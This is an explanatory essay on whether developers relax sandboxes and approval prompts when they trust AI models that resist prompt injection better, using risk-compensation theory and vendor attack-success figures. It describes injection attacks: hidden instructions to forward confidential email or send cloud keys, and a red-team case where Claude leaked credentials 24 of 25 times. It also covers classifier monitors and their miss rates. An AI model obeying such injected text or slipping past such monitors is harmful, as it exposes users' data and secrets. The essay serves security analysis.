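# Do Developers Drop Outer Defenses When They Trust a Robust AI Model?

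## Robust models, outer defenses and risk compensation

A coding agent is an AI language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code, run commands and open web pages. Suppose a developer runs Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, on a laptop and asks it to move a project to a newer version of a software library. The agent looks up the library's documentation on the web, changes the code and runs the tests. The laptop also holds the access keys to the firm's cloud account, so the developer has switched on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's commands can read, change or contact. The sandbox is slightly inconvenient because Docker, a program that many projects rely on, does not work inside it (according to Anthropic's user guide, *Sandboxing*).

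In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark of resistance to manipulation. By November the company had moved on to version 5.2, the subject of its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Each release reopens the question of whether developers still need the sandbox. If many decide they don't, a better model could leave them no safer than before, or less safe. Road safety researchers have worried about the same pattern for decades. They call it risk compensation, which means taking more risk, or less care, because one feels better protected.

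### What the model resists, and what stands around it

The vendor here is Anthropic, which trains the model. A developer is any person or firm that builds with the model or runs it. The main form of manipulation that worries both is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model will read to try to turn it against its user. For example, a documentation page might contain invisible instructions for any AI reader to copy the cloud keys to an outside server. Anthropic gave an office example when it announced its model Claude Opus 4.5. A user asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests, but one of the emails contains instructions, in white text the user doesn't notice, to forward every message containing the word "confidential" before drafting the replies.

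Built-in robustness is a model's own trained resistance to prompt injection, without help from the software around it. Anthropic trains it through reinforcement learning, exposing the model to injections planted in simulated web pages and rewarding it for recognizing them and refusing to comply. Vendors usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach their goal. This rate means little unless they also report which attacks were used and how many attempts were made. A serious test uses an adaptive attacker, who changes method after seeing what the defense stops. The rate also depends on whether the test targets the model alone or the model with safeguards around it. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.5, the rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards, and only the 8.0% figure measures built-in robustness.

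An outer defense is any protection outside the model. The sandbox, for example, limits damage even after an attacker has fooled the model, but developers need to know what it covers. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox in Claude Code covers only shell commands. The tool that fetches web pages runs outside it, so the sandbox will not keep the poisoned page away from the model. By default, it also lets commands read the file with the cloud keys. It does restrict where commands can send data, because they must go through a proxy that checks each host against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. The web tool follows separate permission rules, and data could still leave through it. A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access, because a hijacked agent can send the keys away if the network is open, and can tamper with the system until it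 gets network access if the files are unprotected.

Third parties can also build sandboxes. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) presented three prototypes that restrict commands run by the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi to the folders and hosts the user allows. The restrictions are the same whichever model the agent uses.

Limited permissions remove abilities that the task does not need. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete records, even if an attacker has misled it. An approval prompt holds an action until a person allows it, which stops the actions that person recognizes as wrong. A filter, often a small AI model called a classifier, scans incoming text or proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous, though it misses some. A log does not prevent damage, but it can help the developer find and repair it afterwards.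 It does not always help, because after a successful injection the log may show only an ordinary, authorized request, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) notes.

Defense in depth means layering defenses so that no single failure causes the harm. The layers help less when one cause can defeat several of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. In Claude Code, for example, when a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask the user for permission to run it outside. A single prompt injection that gets past the model's training can therefore also get past the sandbox if the user carelessly approves the request.

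### Compensation and its relatives

James Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, described risk compensation as the theory that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, sets out the economists' version, which goes back to Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules. The behavior is rational, because a driver wants to arrive quickly as well as safely. When a new safety device makes speed less dangerous, the driver goes a little faster. The driver is probably still safer than before, but by less than the engineers predicted. Peltzman's theory leaves the size of the effect open. For a developer using a more robust model, the benefit comparable to a faster trip is uninterrupted work.

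Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim than risk compensation. The psychologist Gerald Wilde held that people have a target level of risk and continually adjust their behavior to bring the risk they perceive back to it. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), from the International Labour Organization, treats the road accident rate as the output of this feedback loop, and Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* compares the process to a thermostat. On this theory, people eventually cancel the whole safety benefit of any device that doesn't change their target. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation is at best partial*, a study of behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes compensation, which is a pattern in what people do, from homeostasis, which is a psychological mechanism that might explain it. A developer who drops one approval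 prompt because a new model feels safer has compensated, but showing that the developer was restoring a target level of risk would take far more evidence.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Kenneth Arrow and Mark Pauly brought the idea into economics in the 1960s. The standard example is an insured driver who takes fewer precautions because the insurer covers the loss and cannot monitor the driving. Moral hazard doesn't depend on feeling safer, so a developer who knows that a new model is no more robust may still skip the sandbox if the data at risk belong to customers. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they are responsible for reviewing commands before approving them, so it has not offered to bear their losses.

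In substitution, a developer deliberately replaces one defense with another that it judges at least as good. Anthropic did this with Claude Code, which at first asked permission for every write, command and network request. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and the company concluded that they paid less attention the more requests they saw. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent runs largely without asking, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. Users may well have ended up safer, even with fewer approval prompts.

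A robust model may not be a fair substitute for the sandbox, because the two protect against different attacks. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into launching Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Claude sent out the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instruction came from the user, resistance to hidden text in web pages would not have helped, but a limit on outgoing traffic would have blocked the theft. In Anthropic's "auto mode", a classifier approves commands in place of a person and lets through about 17% of overeager actions. The company recommends auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and rejects it as a replacement for one.

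An observer who sees only the developer's settings cannot tell substitution from compensation, because the developer turns off the sandbox in both cases. The difference is whether the developer compared the defenses threat by threat or just felt safer.

### How much of the benefit disappears

The offset is the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that people lose by changing their behavior:

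offset = 1 − (actual risk reduction ÷ risk reduction expected if behavior had not changed)

Suppose a firm's agents cause ten damaging incidents a year. If nobody changed anything else, a more robust model would cut that to four, an expected reduction of six.

| Incidents per year after the upgrade | Actual reduction | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0% |
| 7 | 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | −2 | 133% |

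The upgrade has done net harm only at twelve incidents. A 50% offset is disappointing, but the firm still has three fewer incidents than before.

Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, wrote the same relation as actual change = (1 + f) × expected change, where f represents the users' reaction, so the offset is −f. The offset is negative when people grow more careful, as they sometimes do. Evans suggests, for example, that fastening a seat belt may remind a driver of crashes.

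Evans also describes an experiment on private roads in which better acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of margin when they crossed in front of an oncoming car. They accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset about 74% of the added margin. Gibson and Crooks expected a full offset from better brakes in 1938, though they reasoned this without measuring it. They thought the driver would learn the new stopping distance and leave only the same relative margin as before. Painted crosswalks showed more than a full offset. In a five-year comparison of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crosswalks, drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians in the marked ones, relative to the number crossing. Evans interprets this to mean that the paint made pedestrians feel secure while drivers took no extra care.

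The formula depends on the reduction that would have happened if behavior had stayed the same, which nobody observes. If a vendor's test overstates a model's robustness, the firm will get a smaller reduction than it expected, and the formula will show an offset even though no one dropped any defenses.

### When people compensate

Many safety measures don't lead to risk compensation. Hedlund proposed four conditions for it, which Vrolix lists as visibility, effect, motivation and control. People must notice the measure, it must affect them physically or change how safe they feel, they must have a reason to change their behavior, and they must be free to change it.

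Developers notice built-in robustness only indirectly. A driver can feel better brakes, but a developer may see nothing when a model ignores a hidden instruction. Evans expected the guard beams inside car doors to change almost nobody's driving because most drivers do not know they are there. But vendors announce robustness, so developers can learn about it from the announcements. There is also some evidence that people can react to protection without being aware of it. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted volunteers with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although they faced no danger that the helmet could protect them from. These laboratory tasks are very different from choosing a model's security settings.

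Whether robustness affects the developer is harder to predict. Several of the studies that Vrolix reviews found that drivers compensate more for equipment that prevents crashes, such as antilock brakes, than for equipment that makes crashes less harmful, such as airbags. A robust model is more like antilock brakes because it makes an incident less likely, while a sandbox is more like an airbag. This suggests that developers would compensate strongly for robustness. But one explanation for the difference is that drivers get immediate feedback from brakes, and developers get very little from robustness. They see weeks pass without an incident, which would also happen with a less robust model that no one had attacked.

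Motive is easier to establish. Clemson News describes compensation as especially likely when the risk brings comfort, convenience or faster work, and a developer without a sandbox gets at least the last two. A developer working alone also has control over the risk, because Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and a single command turns it on. In a firm, administrators can require the sandbox, and by Hedlund's rule people under tight control do not compensate.

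### From a claim to a higher risk

Robust models do harm in this way only if a vendor claims that a model resists manipulation, a developer believes the claim, the developer therefore drops a defense, and net risk rises as a result. Any of these four steps may not happen, so each needs its own evidence.

The claim that a model is robust may come with a warning, as when Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.5 that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection". Developers may also discount the claim as advertising, or believe it but keep the sandbox because their employer requires it or because it also limits the damage from malicious software packages, a risk that doesn't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection.

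Developers may work without a sandbox for reasons unrelated to trust in the model. The sandbox is off by default, so many may never have had one to drop, and others will switch it off because Docker failed. Trust can also increase the possible damage while every setting stays the same, because developers give the model more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused out of hand to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine.

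A developer who drops the sandbox purely out of trust in the new model may still lower overall risk, if the model prevents more harm than the sandbox did. Risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. The more robust model makes a failure less likely, but removing the sandbox makes it more damaging, so overall risk can rise or fall.

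## Three views of what developers will do

Whether a more robust model raises or lowers risk depends partly on how developers respond to it, and people who study safety disagree about what to expect. Some economists and psychologists would predict that developers will use the added protection to work faster and less carefully. Injury researchers have mostly answered that the safety lost this way is small, and that worrying about it is itself harmful. AI vendors take a third view, that some outer defenses do so little that developers are right to replace them. Those who wrote about road safety did not have coding agents in mind, and some of their arguments apply to agents better than others.

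### Protection invites risk

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated risky driving as a choice to accept a higher chance of a crash in exchange for getting somewhere faster. In 1966 the United States began to require seat belts and other safety devices in new cars. These made a crash less harmful to the person inside, so drivers had less reason not to hurry. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) thought it plausible that the rules had reduced the real losses from an accident by more than the market would have, and had prompted offsetting responses from drivers. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) summarizes his view as a "demand for risk" that depends on how much drivers want to earn and how much they expect to lose in a crash.

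The reasoning fits in one line. Let x be how hard someone drives, B(x) the benefit of driving that way, p(x) the chance of a crash and L the driver's loss if one happens. The driver speeds up until a little more hurry is worth exactly what it costs:

B′(x) = p′(x) × L

A seat belt lowers L, so the right-hand side falls and the driver moves to a higher x. Crashes become more frequent, but each one does less damage to the driver. If the belt halves L, the driver's expected loss, p(x) × L, rises only if crashes more than double. Even then, the driver chose the extra speed and has no grounds for complaint. Pedestrians do, because they face the higher p without any reduction in their L. Peltzman concluded that extra deaths outside the car had cancelled out the lives saved inside it.

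For a developer, x might be how long an agent runs unsupervised and how many systems it can reach. A more robust model lowers the chance that any given page hijacks the agent, which lowers the expected harm from unsupervised work in the same way. One quick way to increase unsupervised work is to switch off the defenses that interrupt the agent. If the data at risk belong to the firm's customers, those customers bear the risk, as pedestrians do in the driving case.

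In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview in the university's business school magazine, Peltzman calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He says he never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt. But he still expects any regulation to cause some offsetting behavior, because it stops people from doing what they want without changing why they want it.

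Gerald Wilde made a stronger prediction. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he concluded that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the population's target level of risk. His article for the ILO Encyclopaedia illustrates this with an imaginary cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette smoked. If only concern for their health limits how much smokers smoke, each will smoke twice as many and run the same risk as before. Fewer smokers will quit and more people will start, so total deaths from smoking will rise. Wilde then supposes that people will give up other unhealthy habits that they enjoy less, until the overall lifestyle-related death rate returns to about its original level.

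Wilde accepts that better engineering can reduce accidents per kilometer, but he expects accidents per hour on the road, or per head of population per year, to stay constant. Suppose a new model halves the number of incidents per task, and a firm responds by giving its agents twice as many tasks. The firm has as many incidents a year as before, as Wilde would predict. But it also gets twice as much work done, and its managers may reasonably consider that a good trade.

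Wilde allows one exception, which is that actual risk can stay above or below the target if people consistently misjudge it, just as a house stays too cold when the thermometer always reads too high. Drivers eventually correct their estimates because they see and hear about crashes. The exception makes his theory more worrying for AI agents, because developers may not notice a successful prompt injection at all if it looks like an ordinary request in the log. They could accept more risk than they would knowingly choose for a long time.

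John Adams, a geographer at University College London, kept the idea of a risk thermostat but held that people differ in how much risk they accept. In his version, the rewards of risk encourage a person to take more of it, and the sense of danger discourages them. Accidents that people suffer or hear about adjust that sense of danger. Time magazine reported his best illustration, a car with a sharp stake mounted in the middle of the steering wheel. The stake makes the car more dangerous, but the driver would surely take more care.

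Adams thinks that something like the reverse happened with seat belts. In *Seat belts*, he blames Britain's 1983 belt law for pedestrian and cyclist deaths that continued year after year, based on his reading of the British figures. He sees the same behavior in people who insure the contents of their homes and then take less care about locking up. In *Risk compensation deniers*, Adams (2007) points to "shared space", a style of street design originated by the Dutch engineer Hans Monderman, in which designers remove curbs, road markings and signs so that drivers feel less certain and slow down. Anthropic built a very mild version of the stake into Claude Code by naming the setting that turns off every approval prompt `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

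### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) reach an even gloomier conclusion in *AI Safety*, and their main argument doesn't depend on anyone feeling safer. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip and help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because it would turn a few broken bones into a possible death.

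They then argue that AI safety has the same structure:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

These premises imply that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The authors present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and they exempt ordinary precautions from the argument. Precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments or locking the front door don't obviously help a danger to grow.

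Something similar can happen inside a firm, though a stolen cloud key is far less serious than 10,000 deaths. Each month without an incident is a reason to give the agent access to one more system, so a model that resists attacks for longer may have access to much more by the time one succeeds.

The main reply is to reject the first premise, that failure is inevitable. Suppose that without a safety measure an AI system fails early and does 10 units of damage, while with the measure it fails later and does 40. If failure is certain in both cases, the measure quadruples the damage. But if the measure also reduces the chance that the system ever fails to 20%, the expected damage is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so the measure is worth having. Readers who discussed Cappelen and colleagues online objected that the premise of inevitable failure assumes the conclusion. They added that the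 central safety measure is to pause AI development, which corresponds to getting the climber in the story to stop.

Cappelen and colleagues anticipate the first objection, which they call Optimism. They answer that having fewer disasters only means waiting longer for the next one, by which time AI will be more powerful. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it will. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits their reliability. Safety also gets much harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. And if people use AI to keep AI safe, even a brief period in which the harmful capacities get ahead is enough for a disaster.

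This is a serious answer if the danger has no upper limit, but somebody sets the limit for a coding agent. An agent with read-only access to one database can do only limited damage, however capable it is, and the firm can keep its access at that level. The philosophers say they do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as nets and cushions under the climber, unless it speeds up the development of more powerful systems. They also concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because a falling climber could grab one.

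Built-in robustness mainly makes a failure less likely, as chalk does for a climber, while a sandbox mainly limits the harm from a failure, as a net does. The argument gives a developer little reason to refuse a more robust model, but it does give a reason to keep the sandbox as the potential harm from a failure grows.

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, adds a behavioral version. It assumes that company leaders will hold back an AI system while it has a safety problem they can see and understand. Solving that problem removes their reason to wait, even if less visible problems remain, so the work might do more harm than good. Prompt injection is easy to see because it has benchmarks and vendors publish its success rate with new models. If that rate falls, a manager could decide to deploy an agent whose other weaknesses nobody has measured.

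### Most of the protection survives

Injury researchers had a practical reason to care whether Wilde was right, because most of their work would be useless if he was. In 1998, Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, published a rebuttal of risk homeostasis. They accused Wilde of citing evidence selectively, because he included an article claiming that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively but left out the many studies that found fewer driver deaths in such cars. They concluded that the theory had almost no empirical support.

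The Institute also criticized Adams. After describing the idea that people offset added safety by taking more risk, it asked, "It's a stretch, isn't it?" Adams quoted the question and replied that the idea was becoming conventional wisdom, citing British government guidance on street design among other examples. This reply is weak because officials can also adopt mistaken theories.

Critics also complain that risk homeostasis is too hard to refute. If crashes fall at a dangerous junction after engineers rebuild it, a defender can say that they have moved to another junction. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate between Wilde, Robertson and Pless, raises this possibility. If deaths fall nationwide, the defender can say that the target level of risk has fallen too. Unless someone measures the target separately, the theory can accommodate almost any result.

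None of this counts much against the milder theory. Peltzman says that his critics accept the idea of an offsetting response and dispute only its size in particular cases. A researcher could think that drivers' responses offset a fifth of the benefit of a new device and still recommend it.

Protection may also make some people more careful. Someone who has taken one precaution has been thinking about the danger, and so may take others. A vendor's announcement of how well a new model resists hijacking by web pages is meant to reassure developers, but it may also be how some of them first learn that such attacks are possible. Some might then turn on a sandbox they had never thought about before. How often this happens is an empirical question, but counting only the developers who relax would miss it.

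This view also holds that warnings about risk compensation do harm. In the BMJ in 2020, Eleni Mantzari, James Rubin and Theresa Marteau addressed the fear that people in face masks would neglect other precautions against COVID-19. They argued that the idea of risk compensation was a greater threat to public health than the behavior itself, because the idea could delay effective measures.

Delaying the upgrade does harm even if the warning is partly correct. For the firm whose agents cause ten incidents a year, an upgrade with a 50% offset still prevents three. If the security team spends a year studying the problem before allowing the upgrade, the firm has three incidents it would have avoided.

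Similar fears surround pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that people without HIV take to avoid infection. *Give PrEP a chance* questions whether risk compensation is a valid way to think about the behavior of people who take it. It objects, among other things, that researchers have confused compensation with disinhibition, which is a loss of self-restraint. Someone who compensates is still weighing risks against benefits, whereas a drunk person who takes a stupid risk may have stopped caring. The distinction is useful for software too, because a developer who turns off all approval prompts out of frustration may not have thought about the model's robustness, and might have done the same with a weaker model.

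This second view also applies to agents, but with one difficulty. A driver who feels safer may go slightly faster, but the belt stays on and the brakes still work, whereas a developer can remove an entire layer of defense with one setting. If one firm in twenty drops its sandbox and the other nineteen change nothing, the average offset may be small while that one firm is badly exposed. A small average offset is enough for a public health agency that cares about the total, but it is less reassuring to that firm's customers.

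### Some defenses deserve to go

AI vendors start from the drawbacks of outer defenses. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default approval prompts keep developers from starting a large task and walking away, so some developers skip all the checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that sandboxes are safe but need a lot of upkeep, because someone must configure each new capability. Any task that needs access to the network or the host machine also breaks the sandbox's isolation. Users accept 93% of the manual prompts anyway.

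The best part of this case is its comparison of a less strict defense that developers leave on with a strict one that they switch off. The strict one then protects nobody, so the less strict one may be an improvement. Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt at such a defense. A classifier reviews the riskier actions, while harmless ones, such as reading a file, go through without review. Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents of web pages and files, where an attacker might hide instructions.

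The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and errs on the side of blocking, and the second takes a more careful look at whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic's tests show what the second stage buys:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous "overeager" actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic chose to let auto mode miss more dangerous actions so that it would interrupt developers far less often. It says auto mode is a substantial improvement for developers who had turned off every check, but "arguably a regression" for those who read each request carefully. It does not consider auto mode a substitute for a careful person when the agent is working on critical systems.

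The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of how useful the prompts were than it seems, because it doesn't show what share of dangerous requests people stop. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of which are dangerous. A careful user might reject 70 requests, including all five dangerous ones. An inattentive user who rejects 70 at random will probably stop none of the five, but will have the same 93% approval rate.

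Anthropic's test of the classifier can't settle this either. The 17% miss rate is about nine misses out of only 52 real actions. Some of those actions are in the set because an employee had refused them, so comparing the classifier with human reviewers on this set would favor the humans.

Anthropic's example also falls short of the broader claim that developers can drop outer defenses because the model is robust. Anthropic replaced one outer defense with another, the classifier. It does expect the model to provide more of the protection in future, and says that auto mode will become more secure as the classifier's coverage and the model's judgment improve.

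Security staff have limited time, and every sandbox rule takes some of it. If a new model already stops nearly everything a filter was catching, the hours spent maintaining the filter would do more good elsewhere. It would be unfair to call an engineer careless for dropping the filter on these grounds, since they have compared the two defenses and kept the better one.

However, the comparison has to include failures that the defenses share. When auto mode launched, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a developer could run the agent on the same model, so the two might well have the same blind spots. Hiding web pages from the classifier helps against planted instructions, but it doesn't help if both copies of the model misjudge how much damage a command will do. A limit on network access doesn't depend on that judgment, which is a reason to be slower to give it up.

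### Where the views part

The most direct disagreement is over the size of the offset. Wilde expects it to reach 100% in the long run, but O'Neill and Williams think the evidence doesn't come close to supporting that. If researchers consistently found offsets of around 40%, Wilde would be wrong, while Peltzman and most of his critics could accept the result.

Even a well-measured offset for drivers may not apply to developers. A driver decides alone and may die from a mistake. A developer has oversight from colleagues, an employer and perhaps an auditor, which should reduce the offset, but usually loses much less personally if the agent leaks data, which should increase it. Firms also make some of these decisions centrally. For example, Anthropic lets administrators disable auto mode for everyone, so a cautious manager can overrule less cautious developers. A manager who trusts the model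 too much may remove a defense for all of a firm's developers.

The views also differ on why developers remove defenses. Peltzman, Wilde and Adams would all say developers do so because they are safer or feel safer. Anthropic attributes ignored prompts to fatigue. If fatigue is the only cause, developers will drop prompts at the same rate whether their model is robust or not. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to change what developers believe about a model's robustness while keeping the prompts equally annoying.

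The remaining dispute is about how much protection the dropped layer provided, more than about psychology. Many developers might drop a defense with almost no harm if all they gave up was a prompt they had stopped reading, while a few could do a great deal of harm by removing the sandboxes around their firms' production keys.

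## What robustness figures show and when dropping a defense raises risk

A developer considering dropping a layer needs to know how often attacks get past the model, and how often those same attacks would then get past the layer. Vendors publish many figures for their models and far fewer for the layers. Even the figures for models are hard to interpret, because two accurate figures for the same model can differ widely. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers beat its model Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time, and in September it reported a test in which 90.93% of attacks on the same model succeeded.

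### What the vendors report

The 8.0% and 1.4% figures for Opus 4.5 date from November 2025. Anthropic had tested its browser agent against an automated adaptive attacker that combined known injection techniques and had 100 attempts at each test environment. Anthropic warned at the time that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

Those rates are for individual attacks, and an attacker who fails can try again. Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public contests in attacking AI models, tested Opus 4.5 with especially strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. Some rival models did much worse, with rates as high as 92%.

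If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts and more than 99% in 100. The actual rates are lower, which suggests that attacks on the model fail in some situations however often they are repeated and succeed fairly easily in others.

For Opus 5, Anthropic used a newer Gray Swan benchmark, developed with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Its 1,130 attacks, spread across 28 scenarios, were chosen because they had worked well against several models. The chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic tested the model without extra safeguards, so the drop reflects built-in robustness.

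Anthropic adds probes to many of its products. These scan tool results, such as the text of a web page, and flag likely injections before the model acts on them. Some products also have the auto mode classifier. The table below separates the model from these additions. The later figures come from the July report on Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 (its most capable generally available model that September), and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

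| Model | Attacks | Tester | Attempts | Model alone | With vendor's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Known techniques, in a browser | Anthropic | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 5 | 1,130 contest attacks | Anthropic, on Gray Swan's benchmark | Any success within 15 | 2.0% | not reported |
| Opus 5 | Automated attacker, 40 coding scenarios | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's tool | 200 per scenario | 0.56% | 0.18% (probes only) |
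| Opus 5 | Professional attackers, 129 browser scenarios | Anthropic | 10 per scenario | 3.70% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Professional attackers, 110 browser scenarios | Anthropic | 10 per scenario | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | Same 110 browser scenarios | Anthropic | 10 per scenario | 2.64% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,804 contest attacks | Gray Swan | Any success within 15 | 1.0% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | Same 1,804 attacks | Gray Swan | Any success within 15 | not reported | 9.2% (public service) |
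| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 72 scenarios | Trajectory Labs | 10 per scenario | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The figures for Anthropic's rivals deserve some caution because Anthropic published them. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not include safeguards. Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs for its test, and it acknowledges that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewing safeguard shortly before the results came out. But the attacks had been tuned against Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, which should not have put OpenAI at an obvious disadvantage. The gap between 19% and Anthropic's results is too large for small differences in setup to explain.

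One good result is also weak evidence of how a model will perform elsewhere. When Opus 5 came out, Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, called it "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). That was true on Gray Swan's benchmark, but when the same report tested the models without safeguards in coding and browser tasks, the older Sonnet 5 did better, with 0.31% against Opus 5's 0.56% in coding and 0.93% against 3.70% in the browser.

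In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5's Gray Swan result the best yet. In July's browser test, however, 29.7% of attacks on the model succeeded without safeguards, about eight times the rate for Opus 5. VentureBeat reported a similar difference between settings for the earlier Opus 4.6. No attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A developer who moves an agent from a code editor to a web browser therefore needs a new attack success rate, measured in the browser.

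### Who gets the zero

The press soon reported Opus 5's 0% result in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains further down that the result holds only with auto mode on, and that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. A developer who reads only the headline could easily conclude that the model is immune.

Anthropic's safeguards belong to particular products. Its office agent, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes, so the 3.70% figure does not apply to Cowork users. A firm that connects Opus 5 to its own browser tool cannot assume it has the same protection. Until it checks which safeguards run in its setup, 3.70% is a better starting estimate than zero.

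A robustness figure for a model alone can reflect the responses of two models. Anthropic's safety classifiers redirect some of Fable 5.1's requests, mainly those that look like hacking, to the older Opus 4.8. In the September coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. The overall attack success rate was 9.26%, but no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

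The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so Fable 5.1 may have faced easier ones, and those 369 requests don't prove that it is nearly immune. The developer's exposure depends on which model answers, so a developer who drops a sandbox because of Fable 5.1's reputation may be relying on Opus 4.8 just when an attack arrives.

### Stronger attacks, worse scores

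Anthropic retired its first browser test because it was no longer useful for comparing models. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without safeguards. Anthropic then collected stronger attacks from professional attackers and ran them against both new and old models. Attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time.

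The original 1.4% is best compared with the 16.7% that Opus 4.5 scored on the new test with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, because the 17.6% was measured without safeguards. The protected agent stopped almost 99 attacks in 100 on the original test and about 83 in 100 on the new one, which used better attacks. The attacks may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic had also changed other parts of the setup by the new test, including how long the model could reason.

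Opus 5's figures changed in a similar way within weeks. By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and the attack success rate within 15 attempts had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. The benchmark had also begun to include redirected requests, but Anthropic found that redirection did not worsen its results.

The jump to 90.93% happened in coding. Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios, then uses it to attack new models in the same scenarios. In September's run, 2.68% of Shade's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts, and at least once in every scenario. With probes on, the rate fell to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

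Anthropic considers this attacker far more dangerous than a real one, because it trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers don't know exactly how a target's agent is set up, and repeated failures may give them away. This is a reasonable defense of the model, but it applies less to a popular agent with default settings, because an attacker can install the same agent and practice on it privately. Anthropic evidently thinks the test is useful, since it plans to make the stronger attacker its main coding test.

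### What zero successes can prove

Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three. This is a good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero.

If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

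upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that faced 1,000 such attacks in a year would suffer about four successful ones, and the test would have had a 5% chance of missing the problem.

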